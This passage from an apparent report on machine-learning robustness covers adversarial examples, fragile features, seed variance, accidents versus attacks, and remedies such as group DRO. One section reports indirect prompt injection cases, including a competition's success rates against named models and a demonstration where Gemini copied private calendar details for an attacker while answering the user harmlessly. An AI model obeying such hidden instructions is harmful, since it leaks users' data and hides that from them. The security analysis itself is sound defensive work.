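If σ is 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is only 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise itself is σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, so the noise has a length of about 39, roughly 170 times the distance to the nearest error. Such long noise so rarely causes an error because almost all of it runs parallel to the boundary. (The small shift that tripled one random-feature model's error also worked by pointing in exactly the wrong direction.)

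So if a model makes occasional mistakes in noise, its errors under tiny adversarial changes need no special explanation. These errors are also hard to eliminate. By the same formula, to move the nearest error from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5, the developer would have to cut the error rate in the same noise from 1% to about 3 in 10 million.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. The results for most pictures were close to the prediction. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a compatible result from 1,000 test images. Accuracy on most images dropped abruptly as the researchers turned a small change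 from a random direction towards the attack direction. A flat boundary would produce such a drop. If the boundary is 0.23 away and the change has length 0.5, the model fails once the change points within about 63 degrees of the worst direction. Random directions rarely cause a failure because they are nearly always close to 90 degrees from the worst direction.

The formula can still be badly wrong for a particular picture or model. For a photograph of a panda, it estimated the distance to the nearest "miniature poodle" error at 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But another attack, which could aim for any wrong label, made the network call the panda an indri, a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. A digit classifier also resisted small changes better after special training but did no better in noise, which could not happen if its boundary were flat.

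One version of the argument works for an error region of any shape. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound does not cover the original picture, which could in principle have no errors near it.

The argument also applies only to noise. A picture of a cow on a beach is not a noisy copy of a picture of a cow in a meadow, so the error rate on beach pictures cannot be used to calculate the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

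In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) offer evidence that ordinary and adversarial errors can differ. They used an artificial visual task in which they could locate the true boundary between the classes and supply almost unlimited training data. Most ordinary errors were close to that boundary, on pictures that people also find difficult, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only altered pictures that the task could have produced, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the rest resembled ordinary errors. So in this task, attacks mostly exploited mistakes on pictures that would never have arisen by accident. Training with random noise reduced adversarial errors in a similar way, which supports the link that Ford and colleagues drew.

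### Predictive features that break easily

The geometry does not explain why the boundary runs so close to ordinary pictures. According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, one reason is that the data contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be a feature, meaning any number calculated from the picture x and scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if

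E[y f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0.

A fragile feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training has no more reason to avoid it than to avoid a shortcut.

To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They might take a picture of a dog, alter it imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". A person still sees a dog, so only the fragile features match the label. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When the new labels were chosen at random, the network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. When every picture in a class got the same wrong label, so that the visible content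 consistently pointed to the wrong answer, it still scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

Fragile features resemble shortcuts, but the two can fail in different circumstances. Grass, a shortcut for recognizing cows, stops being predictive when the pictures come from a beach. A faint pixel pattern may keep predicting the label wherever the model is used, and fail only when an attacker reverses it. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) also warns that a feature's weakness against tiny adversarial changes does not imply weakness under other shifts.

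A published reply to Ilyas and colleagues described their finding as a special case of the familiar principle that models fail under distribution shift because they rely on superficial patterns. It urged researchers to stop focusing on tiny perturbations and to test many other kinds of change. An experiment in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) supports this advice. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet photographs, filtered to leave only fine detail that people could barely see, still reached about 50% accuracy. Blur can destroy that kind of detail without an attacker.

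The data determine whether a developer can avoid fragile features without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial problem in which the most accurate classifier has to use fragile features, so accuracy and robustness are in structural conflict. In a very similar problem, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one, as happens when a problem is underspecified.

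The usual defence, adversarial training, replaces each training picture with the worst altered version that the developer's attack can find. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Crawford and colleagues, it raised accuracy under a standard attack from 0.7% to 61.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%. This looks like a structural conflict, though training may have missed a better model. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that some conflicts of this kind are real. In its analysis, the avoidable error under attack is roughly the avoidable ordinary error plus a separate term for how exposed the decision boundary is to attack, and reducing the second term can increase the first. Attacks and accidents would then share part of their cause, but fixing that part would leave the attacker's other opportunities in place.

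### Weaknesses that depend on the seed

Some attacks use a feature of the data, while others, which Crawford and colleagues call "adversarial bugs", exploit a blind spot in one trained network. To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in the seed. If an altered picture also changes the average prediction of those four, it has probably changed a feature that all the runs learned. If the average hardly changes, the weakness is specific to the attacked network.

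Bugs were common only in weak attacks. When the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks hardly changed the predictions of the other four networks. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. These figures depend on the cutoff the researchers used to separate the two types. The researchers caution that there is probably no sharp boundary between them.

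Bugs fit the definition of underspecification well, since equally accurate networks from one pipeline have them in different places. But they are unlikely to cause many accidents, because ordinary variation in a photograph would usually restore the correct label. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to pictures designed to exploit bugs, the network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. Attacks that were not designed to exploit bugs kept their wrong label about 95% of the time.

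A network's overall resistance to small changes in its input can also depend on the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured this resistance with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within a given limit can alter the network's answer. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and stopped each run when it passed 99.4% accuracy. They ran the verifier on 100 test digits for each network.

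The standard deviation of accuracy across the seeds was 0.057 points. At one perturbation limit, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of the digits, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart. If the ten networks were equally robust and differed only by independent chance on each digit, the standard deviation would be at most about 5 points. The networks therefore differed in robustness, even though their accuracy was nearly the same.

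Some of the difference may come from how easy the networks are to verify, since the verifier had five minutes for each digit and a digit it failed to certify in that time may still have been safe. Either way, a developer who needed a certificate could have got a very good network or a nearly useless one from the same pipeline.

Le and Cao also tested whether seeds that do well on some inputs do well on others, by comparing the certified shares on two halves of the 100 inputs. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars's surface, it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834 depending on the perturbation limit. They conclude that choosing the best seed may not produce a network that is more robust on unseen data.

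The Mars result is too uncertain to show that luck fails to carry over. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.311 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. The certified share also varied much less between seeds on this task. At the limit that gave the lowest correlation, its standard deviation was 5.9 points, and chance variation from individual pictures could account for up to 4.9 of them. A developer can reasonably choose the seed with the most certificates if she confirms the choice on fresh inputs, as she could have done with the MNIST networks. But both halves came from the same source, so the experiment did not test whether luck carries over when the distribution shifts.

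Le and Cao point out that 11 earlier papers claimed improvements of at most 9.85 points in certified robustness without reporting any uncertainty. The comparison is a fair reason to ask for more seeds, but it does not show that the improvements were not real. Le and Cao used small networks with ordinary training, and methods designed to produce certificates may vary less between seeds.

### Whether defences against attacks prevent accidents

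Yin and colleagues compared networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 types of artificial damage. The table shows percent accuracy for some of them, averaged over five levels of severity. AutoAugment trains networks on a varied mixture of altered pictures.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
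| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Pixelated | 73.2 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Altered contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Average of 15 types | 77.3 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Adversarial training helped a great deal with noise and most kinds of blur but nearly tripled the error rate in fog, from 10.0% to 27.4%. The adversarially trained network had higher average accuracy than the ordinary network but scored worse on the benchmark's usual measure, which divides each error rate by the ordinary network's before averaging. A developer building a car for a foggy area would have good reason to prefer the ordinary network.

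Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by the spatial scale of the corruption. Noise changes neighbouring pixels independently, while fog and changes in contrast alter large areas smoothly. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which fog disturbs. The explanation is less good at predicting which training will help. When the team trained a network on artificial noise with the same mixture of scales as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

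A defence against one type of image damage can fail when the damage differs slightly. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy pictures, and it scored 57% on pictures with severe noise. It scored 10% on the published version of the same test, which stores the pictures as compressed JPEG files. Nobody had chosen the compression to fool the network, and a person can hardly see its effect.

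Artificial damage is itself only a stand-in for the changes that a model meets in use. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on both artificial and natural shifts. More accurate models usually do better on new pictures too, so the team measured how far each model exceeded the accuracy expected of it:

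effective robustness = acc_Q − β(acc_P),

where acc_P is accuracy on the standard test, acc_Q is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the trend among models with no special defence. On a newer set of photographs collected to match ImageNet, effective robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to artificial damage and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Few models beat the trend on the new photographs by more than a point or two, so there was little variation to predict. But that is also the practical problem, since the defences had produced almost no benefit there.

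Adversarial training did carry over to some natural changes. Taori and colleagues tested models on short runs of nearly identical video frames and scored them by their worst answer in each run. Adversarially trained models beat the trend by an average of 6.7 points. But those built on ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on this test than the same network with ordinary training, because they made more mistakes to begin with. On artistic renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model with a modified architecture beat the trend by 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

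The evidence remains mixed in newer studies. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) compares several ways of adversarially training large pretrained networks. Its method lost a smaller share of its accuracy than full adversarial training on three of five shifted tests, which included both artificial and natural shifts. Defences against the same attacks can therefore differ in their resistance to other changes. A model with a smaller relative loss can still be less accurate. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 72% loses a tenth of its accuracy, while one that falls from 95% to 84% loses slightly more but remains more accurate.

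*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) notes that researchers often consider adversarial training unreliable even against attacks, because it protects only against the kinds the developer anticipated. A test with random noise can help expose a false defence. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had only made errors harder for an attack to find, and none improved accuracy in noise. The test is easy to run and needs no attacker, but a model that passes it can still fail in bad weather, as the results in fog show.

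## Whether accidents do more harm than attacks

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack but can make it less accurate in fog, so a developer may have to choose which failures to prevent. One view is that accidents matter more than attacks in high-stakes systems, because ordinary use gives a model far more chances to fail than attackers do. Testing that view requires defining "matter more".

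### Chances, failures and harm

The simplest meaning is expected harm. For accidents or for attacks, the expected harm over a year is

H = n × p × h,

where n is the number of occasions on which the model could fail in that way, p is the chance of failure on each occasion and h is the average harm per failure. For accidents, n counts ordinary uses. For attacks, it counts attempts.

A hypothetical system that makes ten million decisions a year and fails harmfully in one of every 10,000 causes 1,000 accidents a year. If attackers make 200 attempts in the same year and half succeed, there are 100 successful attacks. An attempted attack is 5,000 times as likely to cause a failure as an ordinary decision, but accidents are still ten times as common as successful attacks. Attacks therefore do more total harm only if the average successful attack is more than ten times as harmful as the average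 accident.

That could easily be so, because attackers can choose where to strike. Suppose a failure costs 1 unit in 99% of the system's decisions and 100 units in the other 1%. If accidents fall evenly across all decisions, their average cost is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 units,

and 1,000 of them cost 1,990 units. If attackers aim only at the costly decisions, their 100 successes cost 10,000 units. But accidents need not fall evenly. A distribution shift that affected only the costly decisions could put all 1,000 accidents there, at a cost of 100,000 units.

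Underspecification causes only some accidents. If it caused a quarter of them in this example, it would account for 250 failures, and attacks would need to be only 2.5 times as harmful on average to do as much damage.

Even when accidents cause more failures than attacks, a month of work on attacks can prevent more failures. Suppose there are 1,000 accidents and 100 successful attacks a year. If a month of testing would prevent 1% of the accidents, it would prevent ten failures a year. Using that month to close a loophole behind half of the successful attacks would prevent 50.

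### When many sites share a model

Expected harm also leaves out whether failures happen together. Suppose 50 hospitals use software that has a 1% chance of a serious fault each year. The expected number of failures is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year, whether the faults are independent or all 50 hospitals use one model with a common fault. But a common fault creates a 1% chance that all 50 hospitals have a failure in the same year, which is almost impossible if the faults are independent.

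| | Independent faults | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 39.5% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.015% | 1% |
| Chance that all 50 fail | practically zero | 1% |

When all the hospitals' systems share a fault, most years pass without any failure, and then one year they all fail at once. If each failure does the same harm regardless of the others, the average harm over many years is no higher than with independent faults. But when one hospital's system fails, its neighbours can take some of its patients only if their own systems still work, so each failure does more harm when the others fail too. If k simultaneous failures do k² units of harm, for example, the expected harm is about 0.75 units a year with independent faults and 25 with a shared one.

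But sharing a model also lets one correction repair every copy, as when Waymo updated all its affected taxis. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) discusses this kind of trade-off using normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow set out in 1984. According to the theory, accidents are inevitable in a system whose parts interact in complicated ways and depend tightly on one another. Centralising a system makes it simpler but ties its parts together more tightly. One model is easier to check than 50, but any fault the checks miss will be in every copy.

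Training a separate model for each hospital from the same pipeline would help only with failures that vary between runs. The two kidney models that differed only in their random seed lost mostly different warnings, so two hospitals using them would not have missed all the same patients. Separate training would not have helped with Shah's networks, which would all have relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle.

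Attacks can spread in the same way. An attacker who finds an input that fools one hospital's model can use it at every hospital with a copy.

### Attackers with easier options

Much of the research on attacks assumes an attacker who would be unusual in practice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the assumptions of more than fifty papers on defences. In nearly all of them, the attacker is given a random picture and may change it only slightly. The papers often presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real system in which attackers would need to make their changes unnoticeable.

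A common example of an attack was a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which is reliable and takes no knowledge of machine learning. An intruder at a guarded door would do better with a good disguise, which fools both the guard and the camera, than with glasses designed to fool only the camera. Cars already have to cope with signs that the wind has blown down, and a car that can drive safely through a junction with a missing sign is also protected from the easiest attack.

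An attacker can also submit ordinary, unmodified examples until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed was open to it, and many had made it easier by increasing the error rate on ordinary examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training raised that rate from 5.9% to 12.2%, so an attacker would need to try about eight ordinary pictures on average, down from about 17.

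Gilmer and colleagues tried two crude attacks on a respected defence for handwritten digit recognition. Nobody had broken this defence under the usual rules. Changing unimportant background pixels reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing a randomly placed line across the picture fooled it after a median of six attempts. They concluded that errors found by attackers "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible".

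One of their figures, reproduced from earlier work, puts a number on how common attackers must be before a defence is worthwhile. Let a be the share of inputs that come from attackers, c the accuracy that the defence loses on ordinary inputs and g the accuracy that it gains on attacked ones. If an error under attack is r times as harmful as an ordinary error, the defence reduces total harm when

a × g × r > (1 − a) × c.

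If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the defence in the figure is worthwhile only when attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The adversarial training of Crawford and colleagues lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 60.9, so its threshold is 9.4%. If errors under attack were ten times as harmful, that threshold would fall to about 1%. In the invented system, only 200 of ten million inputs come from attackers. A defence with the same effects on accuracy would be worthwhile there only if an error under attack were about 5,200 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

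This is a good argument against using that defence in that system, but it doesn't show that attackers are rare in general. Gilmer and colleagues describe spam and malware as long-running contests with real attackers who have money at stake. Their criticism also concerns small changes to images, and they made it before companies gave language models access to email and payments.

### Counts of real incidents

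The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm and near misses involving AI, with more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies 200 of them, drawn at random, by how the harm came about. The intentional categories are systems built to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional categories are AI failure, failure of human oversight, and harm from a working system in an unsuitable setting.

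AI failure was by far the most common category, with 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5%). The categories overlap, so the other 111 were not all deliberate. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one. Neither would count as an attack here, because the model did what that person wanted. She also found that most of the attacks in the database took place in experiments and caused no real harm. In one, researchers showed that flaws in Tesla's driver assistance could make a car veer into oncoming traffic. Outside experiments, attacks often involved users persuading chatbots to ignore their safety rules.

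An earlier review by Williams and Yampolskiy also found few attacks. Of the 92 incidents then in the database, eight involved some malicious intent, and at most five of those were attacks. In three of the five, social media users or creators manipulated a system into showing offensive material or producing hate speech, and the other two involved hacking. The remaining three incidents were a faked recording of a public official, a video-game program that exploited a bug, and a set of Wikipedia bots that kept making competing edits.

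Newer counts appear to contradict both studies. MIT's analysis of the same database classifies about half of all incidents as intentional, and its largest category is malicious actors. The AI Incident Database lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, and 261 under AI safety, failures and limitations. A language model assigned these labels, and MIT reports that the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT still advises treating the patterns as indicative.

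The counts disagree mostly because they include different things. The vast majority of incidents in MIT's category of malicious actors are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the systems involved are most often used to make deepfake videos. A deepfake program that produces a convincing fake of a company director has worked as intended. These counts are therefore good evidence that misuse of AI now rivals accidents, at least in press reports, but they don't show that attacks on models rival accidents.

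### What the counts leave out

None of these sources gives the number of uses or attempts behind the incidents, so p cannot be calculated from them. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If the use of AI doubled each year over the same period, reported incidents per use fell by a quarter each year, or about 44% in total.

The counts also depend on what journalists hear about. If the database contained nine accidents for every attack, but the press had learned of only one accident in 100 and one attack in 1,000, there would have been 900 accidents for every 1,000 attacks. Nobody knows whether the database actually undercounts accidents or attacks more. Attacks make dramatic stories, and Hoffmann warns that the database overrepresents events that attract attention. Accidents can also pass unnoticed, as the school-bus violations in Austin did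 until the district reviewed its recordings. But a company may prefer not to disclose a break-in.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which covers 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that AI developers and users report too little. Victims may be unable to report what developers and users leave out. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), most of 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the system, and some of these people may never learn that AI was involved.

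Hoffmann also assumed that harm was unintentional when the evidence was unclear, which favours accidents. Negligence and recklessness lie somewhere between accident and intent. Her assumption probably affects the total for intentional harm more than the total for attacks.

An incident count also gives every entry the same weight. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a financial scam that used AI to take $25.6 million and an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Each could be a single entry, and so could ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, which covered the risk scores of more than 18,000 people. A table of incidents is therefore little help in estimating h.

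"AI failure" is also a much wider category than underspecification. Hoffmann uses it for errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. In one of her examples, an Arkansas program used an algorithm to set hours of home care for people with disabilities. The algorithm handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly and miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Hoffmann does not suggest that an arbitrary choice in training was responsible. At least eleven other incidents are wrongful arrests after mistakes by face recognition software, and the harm occurred only because police acted on those mistakes.

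The AI Incident Database's separate *GMF* labels (for goals, methods and failures) are more relevant to robustness because they record the likely technical causes of some incidents. Generalisation failure is the most common of the causes that annotators considered almost certain, with 68 incidents, compared with 47 for unsafe exposure or access and 39 for distributional bias. Underspecification can cause a generalisation failure, but so can a structural conflict or missing data, and press reports often lack the technical details that would help to distinguish these causes.

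Among reported incidents, accidental failures far outnumber harmful attacks on AI systems. The records don't show which did more harm in total, or how much of the harm underspecification caused.

### The case for putting attacks first

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, included a section dissenting from part of it. His colleagues had argued that a model that makes mistakes on a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the volume is usually irrelevant. For security, it matters more whether an error is easy to find, whether it can be repeated and whether other models share it.

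A model that fails on one input in a billion might run for years in ordinary use without an accident. But an attacker who has found that input can submit it every day, and the model will fail every time until somebody repairs it. The attacker thus raises p in the formula for expected harm from one in a billion to close to 1.

Finding the input can take surprisingly few attempts, since the chance that k independent attempts all fail is only (1 − p)ᵏ.

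*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) gives recent values of p from a public competition. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

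If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 139 tries for an even chance of success at the lowest success rate, 0.5%, and eight at the highest. The average participant made nearly 600. Real attempts are not independent, and an average of 0.5% could combine tasks that are easy to attack with others that nobody could break. But some strategies worked across 21 of the competition's 41 target behaviours and against several model families. An attacker can therefore develop a method against one company's agent and reuse it against another's. Buying different models may not protect 50 sites from a shared attack.

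The competition measured p among people trying to break the models. It did not measure how often criminals try or what they gain. Searches of the public web by Google and the security company Forcepoint, described in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), give some idea of the attempts. Google searched an archive of 2 to 3 billion pages a month and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found one page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money.

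Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did see the same templates on several sites, which suggests organised tools. Google warns that most of the injections it detected were educational material, such as articles about the technique, so a raw count would greatly exaggerate the threat. Even a malicious page does no harm until an agent with enough access reads it and follows its instructions.

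Later reports suggest that the number of indirect prompt injection attempts will grow. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for them. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud used prompt injection to request local data from agents as part of its measures against abuse, and has said it will stop.

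Researchers continue to find weaknesses in agents that people already use. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four teams that broke agents in four ways within ten days, all through the same underlying flaw. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes how researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user later asked Google's Gemini assistant an innocent question about the day's meetings, Gemini copied private details into a new event that the attacker could often read, then gave the user a harmless answer. This was a demonstration, and Google has fixed the flaw. But a victim of a real attack like this would have had nothing to report, so incident databases could easily miss it.

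The number of attacks can also grow much faster than the number of accidents, which increases roughly in line with use. An attacker can put one hidden instruction on a popular web page where agents read it 20,000 times. If it works 5% of the time, it causes 1,000 successful attacks, as many as the invented system's accidents in a year.

Attackers also adapt to defences, whereas natural hazards such as fog do not. Gilmer and colleagues note that researchers had broken 18 published defences that had seemed successful. An attack success rate measured with last year's attacks can therefore greatly underestimate the success of next year's. An accident rate measured under realistic conditions stays accurate for longer, although it changes when the conditions do.

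These advantages are limited because attempts take time and repeated failures can expose the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban someone after the first prohibited upload, which would make a long search impractical. Most of the 2026 evidence also still comes from tests and demonstrations, as it did in Hoffmann's sample. This is a good reason not to treat attacks as the larger source of harm so far, but it is weaker evidence about the future because many agents have only recently become able to spend money or run commands.

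### Which systems fit each view

The case for prioritizing accidents over attacks is strongest when trusted people supply the inputs and outsiders gain little by changing them. For example, a model that reads a hospital's own X-rays makes many routine decisions, and an attacker would first have to get into the hospital's systems, where there are more direct ways to do harm. Meanwhile, ordinary differences between X-ray machines, patients and hospital routines change the model's inputs without anyone intending it. Attacks could matter more if money depended on the output. If an insurer paid clinics according to the model's diagnosis, some clinics would have a reason to alter their images.

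Driving also fits the view that accidents do more harm than attacks, at least for now. Someone can tamper with a sign without understanding a car's software, but this affects one junction, while every car in a fleet may meet school buses and flooded lanes. However, the cars in a fleet share software, so a trick that worked on one could work on thousands. The case that accidents do more harm is weaker if attackers can easily repeat such a trick or send it to the cars remotely.

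Attacks are the main concern for spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition locks, because these systems exist to resist people who want to get past them. Gilmer and colleagues note that developers who deploy malware classifiers often assume a motivated attacker can fool them. Accidents still matter for these systems, because a spam filter that loses an important email can do more harm than one that lets an advertisement through.

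Whether accidents or attacks do more harm varies between AI agents. An agent that works only on a company's own trusted files gives an attacker few openings, but it can still delete the wrong branch after a vague instruction. It can also do damage through the people who rely on it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes how an employee followed an agent's flawed advice and exposed internal data to unauthorised colleagues for more than two hours, with no attacker involved.

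Anyone who can publish a web page can try to attack an agent that reads the open web. Forcepoint's researchers consider a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, and a valuable target if it can send emails, run commands or make payments. For an agent with those powers, the incident counts and contest results don't justify putting accidents first. Its developer can estimate the accident rate from ordinary use, but the number of attacks could multiply within days of someone publishing a working method.

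## Reducing accidental failures in training and in use

To reduce accidental failures, developers have to supply the requirement missing from their data and tests. They can do this by adding new data, constraining the model, or having a person choose between candidate models.

### Three ways to settle the two weights

In the two-weight example, where x₁ always equalled x₂ in training, adding one example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and y = 1 fixes the weights at (1, 0). The developer can also impose a constraint by deleting x₂ from the inputs. Or she can inspect two trained models, with weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and keep the first because she knows that x₂ does not affect the answer. Some error remains in that case, because both models give x₂ some weight.

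A gentler constraint is to train on copies of the examples in which x₂ has a random value and y stays the same. If both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error on the copies is

(1 − w₁)² + w₂²,

which is zero only at (1, 0). Developers of image models do something similar when they randomly crop or recolour their training pictures, a technique called data augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe it as a way of removing features, so it helps only if the developer removes the right ones. Random colour changes would stop a skin classifier from relying on the tint of a particular camera, but they would also hide redness that a doctor would want it to use.

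Even the right data can have too little influence on training. Suppose the developer adds her one new example to a million old ones. The model (0.2, 0.8) predicts 0.2 for the new example, a squared error of 0.64, which averages to only about 0.0000006 over the whole collection. Gradient descent would eventually reach (1, 0), but with inputs of variance 1, it would need more than a million steps just to halve the weight on x₂.

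### Minimising the worst group's error

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, gives rare cases more influence. The developer first sorts the training examples into groups, usually one for each combination of a label and a suspected shortcut. For the cow finder, these would be cows on grass, cows elsewhere, empty meadows and empty scenes without grass. Training then minimises

max over g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from group g,

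instead of the average loss. In practice, the program keeps giving more weight to the examples in whichever group is doing worst. In the two-weight example, the new case would form a group of its own with a loss of 0.64, and training would concentrate on it.

A model's average loss over any mixture of groups cannot exceed its loss on the worst group. If its worst-group loss is low, its average loss will therefore stay low however the proportions of those groups change, but this guarantee does not cover groups that nobody listed.

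Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on three tasks. The first, Waterbirds, was to tell water birds from land birds in pictures that combine a bird with a separate background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land. The second was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. The third was natural language inference on the MultiNLI collection, in which words such as "never" are a misleading clue that two sentences contradict each other.

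With the usual training settings, group DRO did not help on CelebA at all. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without it. The networks had fitted almost every training picture, including the rare ones, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the method had nothing left to reduce. (On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy did rise from 60.0% to 76.9%, although the paper's text describes the two methods as performing similarly.)

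Sagawa and colleagues then kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by adding a much stronger penalty on large weights. With early stopping, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Ordinary training with early stopping reached 6.7%, 25.0% and 66.0%, but this comparison overstates the benefit of group DRO, because early stopping made ordinary training much worse on the two image tasks. Compared with the best ordinary network in the study, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 26, 47 and 12 points, but lowered average accuracy by one to four points.

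A small group remains a problem even then, because a network can do well on the group's few training pictures and badly on new ones. In one Waterbirds network, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding an allowance of C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is an adjustable constant. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 training pictures and the largest has 3,498, so the smallest gets an allowance about eight times as large.

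### Retraining the last layer

The early layers of a network turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer weighs those features to produce a score. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that ordinary networks often compute the features needed to classify pictures correctly but give them too little weight. They trained one network on Waterbirds pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test pictures with every combination of bird and background, but 94% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background.

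Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy starts with a network trained in the usual way, without group labels. The developer keeps every layer but the last unchanged, and fits a new last layer to a small set of examples in which every group is the same size, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this fitting with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights. Once the features are computed, the fitting takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even with more than a million pictures.

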